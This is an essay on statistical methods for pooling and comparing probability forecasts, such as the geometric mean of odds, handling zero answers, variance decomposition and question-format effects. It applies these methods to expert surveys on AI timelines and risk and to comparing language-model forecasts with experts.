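The case for pooling forecasts with the geometric mean of odds is that a very low answer may reflect strong evidence. In Adamczewski's example, one forecast stays at 10% while the other drops from 1% to 0.1%. The arithmetic mean barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the probability from the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

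A commenter on the essay gives a case where the mean clearly fails. Nine people correctly put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. A reply gives a case with the same numbers in which the outlier is better informed. Ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine calculate 1 in 100 million from the length of the sequence. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. An analyst who sees only the numbers can't tell which case applies.

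The geometric mean of odds also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose two experts give probabilities of 1% and 10%, then both learn something that multiplies their odds by five. With the geometric mean, pooling before or after the update gives the same result. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, pooling first gives 22.5% and updating first gives 20.3%.

Commenters on the essay report that the median and the average of log-odds both did better than the mean on resolved yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. This is good evidence for questions of that kind, where forecasters learn from their mistakes, but weaker evidence for questions about extinction, where a tiny probability may come from careful thought or from an answer box labelled "1 in X".

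None of the three rules combines separate evidence. If two experts start at 50%, run independent experiments and each arrive at 25%, someone who knew both results should arrive at 10%, because each experiment cut the odds by a factor of three. If both experts had instead started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined estimate should be 50%. Surveys rarely record where respondents started or how much of their evidence they share, so analysts usually can't make this correction.

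The median is the same whether the analyst works in percentages, odds or log-odds, which is a practical advantage. Its weakness is that it depends only on the middle of the group. If the two most worried researchers in the example lowered their answers from 20% and 90% to 6%, the median would still be 5%.

The choice of pooling method can affect whether an analyst finds a format effect. Suppose that answering as "1 in X" makes the two least worried researchers give probabilities a thousand times lower and leaves the other three researchers' answers unchanged. The mean falls from 23.2% to 23.0% and the median stays at 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 4.0% to about 0.3%. An analyst using the mean or median would report no format effect, while one using the geometric mean of odds would report a fifteenfold effect. Publishing the quartiles or the full list of answers avoids this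 problem.

### What to do with zeros

A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero regardless of the other answers, unless one of them is 100%, in which case the mean is undefined.

Forecasts of zero are common enough to matter. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Vasco Grilo counted five zeros among 157 forecasts of extinction from any cause, seven among 163 for AI and ten among 161 for nuclear war. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, he argues that nobody can be infinitely confident of survival, and supposes these forecasters meant that the risk was astronomically low. He excludes the zeros and converts the other forecasts into annual risks. For AI, the mean is 0.120% a year, the median 0.0129% and the geometric mean of odds 0.0055%.

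His figures also show how much other treatments of the seven zeros would change the result:

| Value given to the seven zeros | Mean annual risk | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.120% | 0.0055% |
| 1 in a million a year | 0.115% | 0.0046% |
| The lowest non-zero answer, about 1 in 8 trillion a year | 0.115% | 0.0023% |
| Zero | 0.115% | 0% |

Leaving out zeros removes only sceptics. Six of the seven zeros for AI came from superforecasters, so omitting them makes that group look slightly more worried, and closer to the experts, than it was. The median avoids this problem because the analyst only has to rank zeros below the other answers.

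Another approach, called winsorising, replaces every answer beyond some limit with the limit. With limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, the geometric mean of odds for the five researchers rises from 4.0% to 6.1%, and with limits of 1% and 99% it rises to 9.4%. Adamczewski tried winsorising on the AI Impacts answers about human-level AI. He could not use the geometric mean directly because, in almost any year, many of the fitted curves were too close to 0% or 100%. Limits of about 1 to 10 in odds gave roughly the same result as the ordinary mean. He considers those limits far too strict, since the survey asked for dates with a 10% and a 90% chance. He also rejects winsorising for a headline figure because the choice of limit is subjective and has a massive effect.

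An analyst who uses the geometric mean should therefore choose the value that replaces zeros before seeing the data, show the result for at least one other value, and report the number of zeros.

### Averaging probabilities or dates

An analyst can average whole distributions in two ways. One is to pick a date and average everyone's probability for it. The other is to pick a probability and average the dates at which each person's distribution reaches it.

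Suppose Ana thinks takeoff will last between 0 and 20 years, with every length in that range equally likely, and Ben thinks the same of 10 to 50 years. Here are the two pooled forecasts:

| | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Width of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 years | 10 years | 18 years | 16 years |
| Ben | 14 years | 30 years | 46 years | 32 years |
| Average of their dates | 8 years | 20 years | 32 years | 24 years |
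| Average of their probabilities | 4 years | 17 years | 42 years | 38 years |

Averaging dates gives a 24-year interval, the average width of Ana's and Ben's intervals. Averaging probabilities gives a 38-year interval because it covers both Ana's short takeoffs and Ben's long ones. Both pooled forecasts have a mean of 20 years. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* reports that, in general, the two methods have the same mean and averaging dates gives the lower variance.

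The difference grows with disagreement. If Ben expected 110 to 150 years instead, averaging the dates would give a range of 55 to 85 years, which is no wider than before and which both of them consider impossible. Averaging the probabilities would keep two separate humps, one for each opinion.

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, compared averaging quantiles with averaging probabilities on 49 studies in which 530 experts answered questions from their own fields that had known answers. For each study, he tested whether the true values fell within the pooled ranges as often as they should. Averaging quantiles, which for a question about time means averaging dates, failed the test at the 5% level in 28 studies, while averaging probabilities failed in two. A third method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on the known questions, failed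 in three but gave narrower and therefore more useful ranges. It had the best combined score in 40 of the 49 studies, although it was scored on the same questions used to set its weights.

Averaging probabilities is the safer choice for takeoff speed, where nobody can check the experts' calibration. People's intervals are usually too narrow, and the extra width from averaging tends to correct this. In Cooke's data, only 140 of the 530 experts would have passed the same calibration test on their own. If every expert is already well calibrated, though, averaging adds their disagreement to ranges that were wide enough, so the pooled forecast is too wide.

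Averaging dates is also a problem when respondents think vastly better AI may never exist. Someone who gives "never" a 40% chance has no date by which they think such AI is 90% likely to exist, so there is nothing to average. Respondents who enter a million years instead make the average useless. Averaging probabilities can include both kinds of respondent, because a chance of "never" keeps a person's cumulative probability below 100%.

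Analysts can also take the median probability at each date. Adamczewski prefers this, though without much confidence, because taking the median date at each probability gives the same curve. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* reports that the median gives a narrower distribution than the mean and is better calibrated when experts are independent and well calibrated. AI researchers probably don't meet those conditions, because they read the same papers and often give ranges that are too narrow.

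### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

Knowing only that Ana's best guess is 10 years and Ben's is 30, an analyst can measure their disagreement but not how sure each of them is. Their full distributions show both. If T is the length of takeoff in the average of their probabilities, n is the number of people, and person i has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the law of total variance gives

Var(T) = (1/n) Σ σᵢ² + (1/n) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²,

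where μ̄ is the average of the means. The first term is the average uncertainty within each person. The second is the disagreement between people.

Ana's variance is 33.3 and Ben's is 133.3, so the first term is 83.3. Their means are each 10 years from the average of 20, so the second term is 100. The total is 183.3, of which 45% is uncertainty and 55% is disagreement.

For a yes-or-no event, a single probability p specifies the whole distribution, with variance p(1 − p). For the five extinction answers, the total variance is 0.178, and disagreement accounts for about 65% of it. Single best guesses are not enough for a quantity such as years, because they leave out each respondent's uncertainty.

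Murphy and colleagues applied this to the LEAP experts, who gave their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles on many questions. The researchers fitted a curve to each expert's answers, averaged the curves' probabilities and split the variance.

| Question | Middle half of the pooled distribution | Uncertainty within experts | Disagreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 7.3–34.6% | 53% | 47% |
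| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 6.9–46.2% | 53% | 47% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2030 | 2.4–15.7% | 41% | 59% |
| The same, 2040 | 8.4–53.8% | 48% | 52% |
| All questions with percentiles | | 49% | 51% |

The share of total uncertainty within experts fell for work hours, from 65% for 2025 to 53% for 2030, but rose for drug sales, from 41% for 2027 to 48% for 2040. These results give little basis for guessing the share for takeoff speed, which the table doesn't cover.

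The fitted curve determines the shape of each expert's distribution outside the 25th and 75th percentiles. Half of the probability lies there, and variance depends heavily on it. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the tails may be less reliable, so they also report simpler figures. For work hours, the middle half of the experts' best guesses ran from 9% to 30%. The median of their 25th percentiles was 9%, and the median of their 75th percentiles was 28%. These two ranges don't rely on a fitted curve, and their similarity is consistent with a nearly even split.

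*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement* (2024) shows that the same kind of split works for a whole family of measures besides variance. One of them uses the average distance between two random draws from a distribution, which gives less weight to extreme values than variance does. With this measure, uncertainty accounts for 66% of Ana and Ben's total and disagreement for 34%, compared with 45% and 55% for variance. A report should name its measure, because a conclusion such as "mostly disagreement" can depend on it.

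A large share of disagreement also doesn't show that the pooled forecast is unusually likely to be wrong. Knüppel and Krüger (2021) prove that under certain conditions, including joint normality, disagreement within such a pool doesn't help to predict the pool's squared error.

Conditional questions can reveal what people disagree about. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' disagreement about those effects came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress. A survey on alignment could use the same approach:

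| | Chance of a fast takeoff | Chance of catastrophe if fast | Chance of catastrophe if slow | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 50% | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| Researcher 2 | 10% | 20% | 4% | 5.6% |
| Researcher 3 | 50% | 2% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

Researchers 1 and 2 disagree only about takeoff speed, while Researchers 1 and 3 agree about takeoff speed but disagree about how dangerous advanced AI would be at either speed. A single question about catastrophe would have produced three different percentages without showing why they differed.

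### Converting one format into another

To compare answers given in different formats, an analyst has to convert them into a kind of information that both formats record. The conversion can't recover information that the original answers left out.

| Original answer | What the analyst can derive without assumptions | What requires an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | Any point probability, quantile or bin | Nothing |
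| Probabilities for a few dates | Limits on the probability for dates in between | The exact probability in between, and everything after the last date |
| Dates for a few probabilities | Whether the chance by a given date is above or below each of those probabilities | The exact chance by that date |
| Typed percentage | Odds, log-odds or a percentage band | A distribution over time |
| Percentage band | The lowest and highest possible average | A single average |
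| Likert option | The share of respondents who chose each option | A probability or an average score |

The limits in the second row are often good enough. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents given fixed years gave HLMI an average probability of 18.3% within ten years, 34.7% within twenty and 54.6% within forty. Provided each person's probabilities never fall as the date moves later, the average for fifteen years must be between 18.3% and 34.7%. Fitting a curve narrows this range to one number, but the extra precision depends on the choice of curve.

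Likert answers should be reported as the share of respondents who chose each option, because the numbers assigned to the options for averaging can change which group has the higher average. If 57% of researchers call alignment harder or much harder than other problems, that result can't be converted into a probability and can only be compared with another group's answers to the same options.

An exact conversion doesn't remove a format effect. The college graduates' two medians for extinction from AI, 2% and 1 in 30 million, still differ when written in the same units.

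Answers that are pooled or compared must also address the same claim. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented forecasts of panelists' votes as probabilities of the AI scenarios. The mistake could not be detected from the numbers alone, because both quantities are percentages.

### Why repeated runs are not a panel

When a researcher asks one model the same question a hundred times, the answers all share any error that the model's training produced, even though they look like survey results.

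If n answers have errors of equal size and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, their average is about as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Suppose that ρ is 0.2 among experts, who read many of the same papers, and 0.95 among runs of one model. A hundred experts are then worth 4.8 independent answers, and a hundred runs are worth 1.05. The correlations are invented, but the gap between the two results would be large for any realistic values.

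If a model gives a full distribution on every run, the law of total variance can split the total variance here too. But the second term is then only variation between runs, and the analyst shouldn't label it disagreement.

The simplest solution is to treat each model as one respondent. The analyst first pools the model's runs, taking the median of single probabilities or averaging the probabilities across distributions, and enters the result once. Adding a hundred runs separately to a survey of a hundred experts would give one model half the responses.

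Several models make a better panel than several runs of one model, but not an ideal one. Different versions from one developer may share data and training methods, and models from different developers learn from much of the same internet. A median across 241 models may therefore reflect far fewer than 241 independent judgments. Reporting one result per developer at least prevents a company with thirty models from dominating the average.

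### Placing a model among the experts

An easy way to compare a model with experts is to report its percentile, the share of experts whose answers are below the model's. This requires no pooling rule, and zeros and other extreme answers cause no trouble.

Suppose a model puts the chance of HLMI at 45% within ten years, 60% within twenty and 75% within forty. When asked for dates instead, it gives twelve years as its 50% date. Adamczewski reports that among AI researchers asked in 2023 about fixed years, the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles for the chance of HLMI within twenty years were 4%, 30% and 75%. The model's 60% is above the median but below the 85th percentile. Among the researchers asked for dates, the same percentiles of the 50% date were 7, 20 and 50 years, so the model's twelve years is earlier than most researchers' answers but well within the range.

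In that format, the model's forecast is eight years earlier than the median researcher's. If the analyst had compared the model's twelve years with the fixed-years half of the sample, whose median probability reached 50% at year forty, the gap would have seemed to be 28 years. Twenty of those years would come from the difference in question format between the two halves of the sample.

Round numbers make percentiles ambiguous. If 40% of experts answer below 10%, 15% answer exactly 10% and 45% answer above it, a model that answers 10% could be at the 40th percentile or the 55th. Reporting all three shares is clearer than choosing one percentile.

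A percentile gives the model's rank among the experts but not its distance from them. For a single probability, the difference in log-odds measures that distance. Suppose the median expert answers 5%. A model that answers 10% differs by 5 percentage points, and a model that answers 0.01% differs by 4.99 points. In log-odds, the differences are 0.75 and 6.27. The first model's odds are about twice the expert's, while the second's are less than 1/500 of the expert's.

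For distributions, the analyst can average the gaps in probability at the dates the survey asked about. The model's answers are 26.7, 25.3 and 20.4 points above the researchers' averages for ten, twenty and forty years, so the average gap is about 24 points. With complete curves, the analyst can instead average the difference in years at every probability. If the experts' pooled curve spreads takeoff evenly over 5 to 35 years and the model's spreads it over 15 to 25, both have a median of 20 years, but they are 5 years apart on this measure because the model is more certain. The measure doesn't work if either side gives some probability to "never".

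Either distance needs a baseline, since individual experts are also far from the average of their peers. The analyst can calculate the same distance between each expert and the average of the other experts. If the typical expert is 25 points away, a model 24 points away is no more unusual than that expert.

A model whose answer is close to the experts' median may just be repeating the published survey result, so the comparison should also include the model's separate prediction of the experts' answers.

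### A matched questionnaire

A fair comparison asks experts and models about the same claims in the same words, and gives each claim to both in two formats. Here is a short version:

| Claim | First format | Second format | Common measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions exists within 10 years of HLMI (assume that HLMI will exist) | The chance within 2, 10 and 30 years | The years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, or "never" | Whether the chance within 10 years is at least 50% |
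| When HLMI first exists, its developers can reliably make it pursue the goals they intend | A typed percentage | Five percentage bands | The band |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | A typed percentage | "1 in X" | Log-odds |

The common measures need no fitted curves. For the takeoff question, the analyst counts the respondents whose 50% date is ten years or less and compares their share with the share in the fixed-years half. For the alignment question, the analyst sorts the typed percentages into the five bands and compares the share in each band.

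The survey would run as follows:

1. Write one text for each claim, with the same definitions, background and examples for everyone. Only the instruction on how to answer should change.
2. Assign each expert at random to one format for each claim.
3. Give the model both formats of every claim, in separate conversations and with the same number of runs. Use several paraphrases, and show the same paraphrases to random groups of experts.
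4. Question the model before publishing the experts' results, so that it can't look them up or learn them in training.
5. Before collecting any answers, write down the pooling rule, the conversions, the value for zeros, the treatment of "never" and refusals, and the rule for percentages on the border between two bands.
6. Pool the model's runs into one answer per format, and compare it with the experts who used that format.
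7. Report the format effect next to the gap between experts and model.

Here are invented results for the extinction question, with log-odds in brackets:

| | Typed percentage | "1 in X" | Format effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 5% (−2.94) | 1 in 1,000 (−6.91) | 3.96 |
| Model | 10% (−2.20) | 1 in 200 (−5.29) | 3.10 |
| Model minus expert | 0.75 | 1.61 | |

The model gives a higher probability than the median expert in both formats, but the size of the gap depends on the format. The model's odds are about twice the median expert's in percentages and about five times the median expert's in "1 in X". Both gaps are much smaller than the effects of changing the format, which can shift the same experts' median odds about fiftyfold. A report that gave only the twofold gap would leave this out.

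A researcher who took the experts' typed percentages from a published survey but asked the model for "1 in X" would compare 5% from the experts with 1 in 200 from the model. The model would appear to rate the risk far lower than the experts do, with odds about ten times lower, even though it gives a higher probability than they do when both use the same format, whichever format that is.

Each difference also needs a margin of error. For the experts, the analyst can draw a new sample of the same size from the answers, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the median. Doing this a thousand times shows how much the median varies. For the model, the analyst should resample the paraphrases together with all their runs, since resampling single runs would again treat one model as a panel. If the gap between experts and model reverses between the two formats, and chance can't explain the reversal,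 the analyst should publish both gaps and not average them, because the survey can't establish whose answers show more concern.
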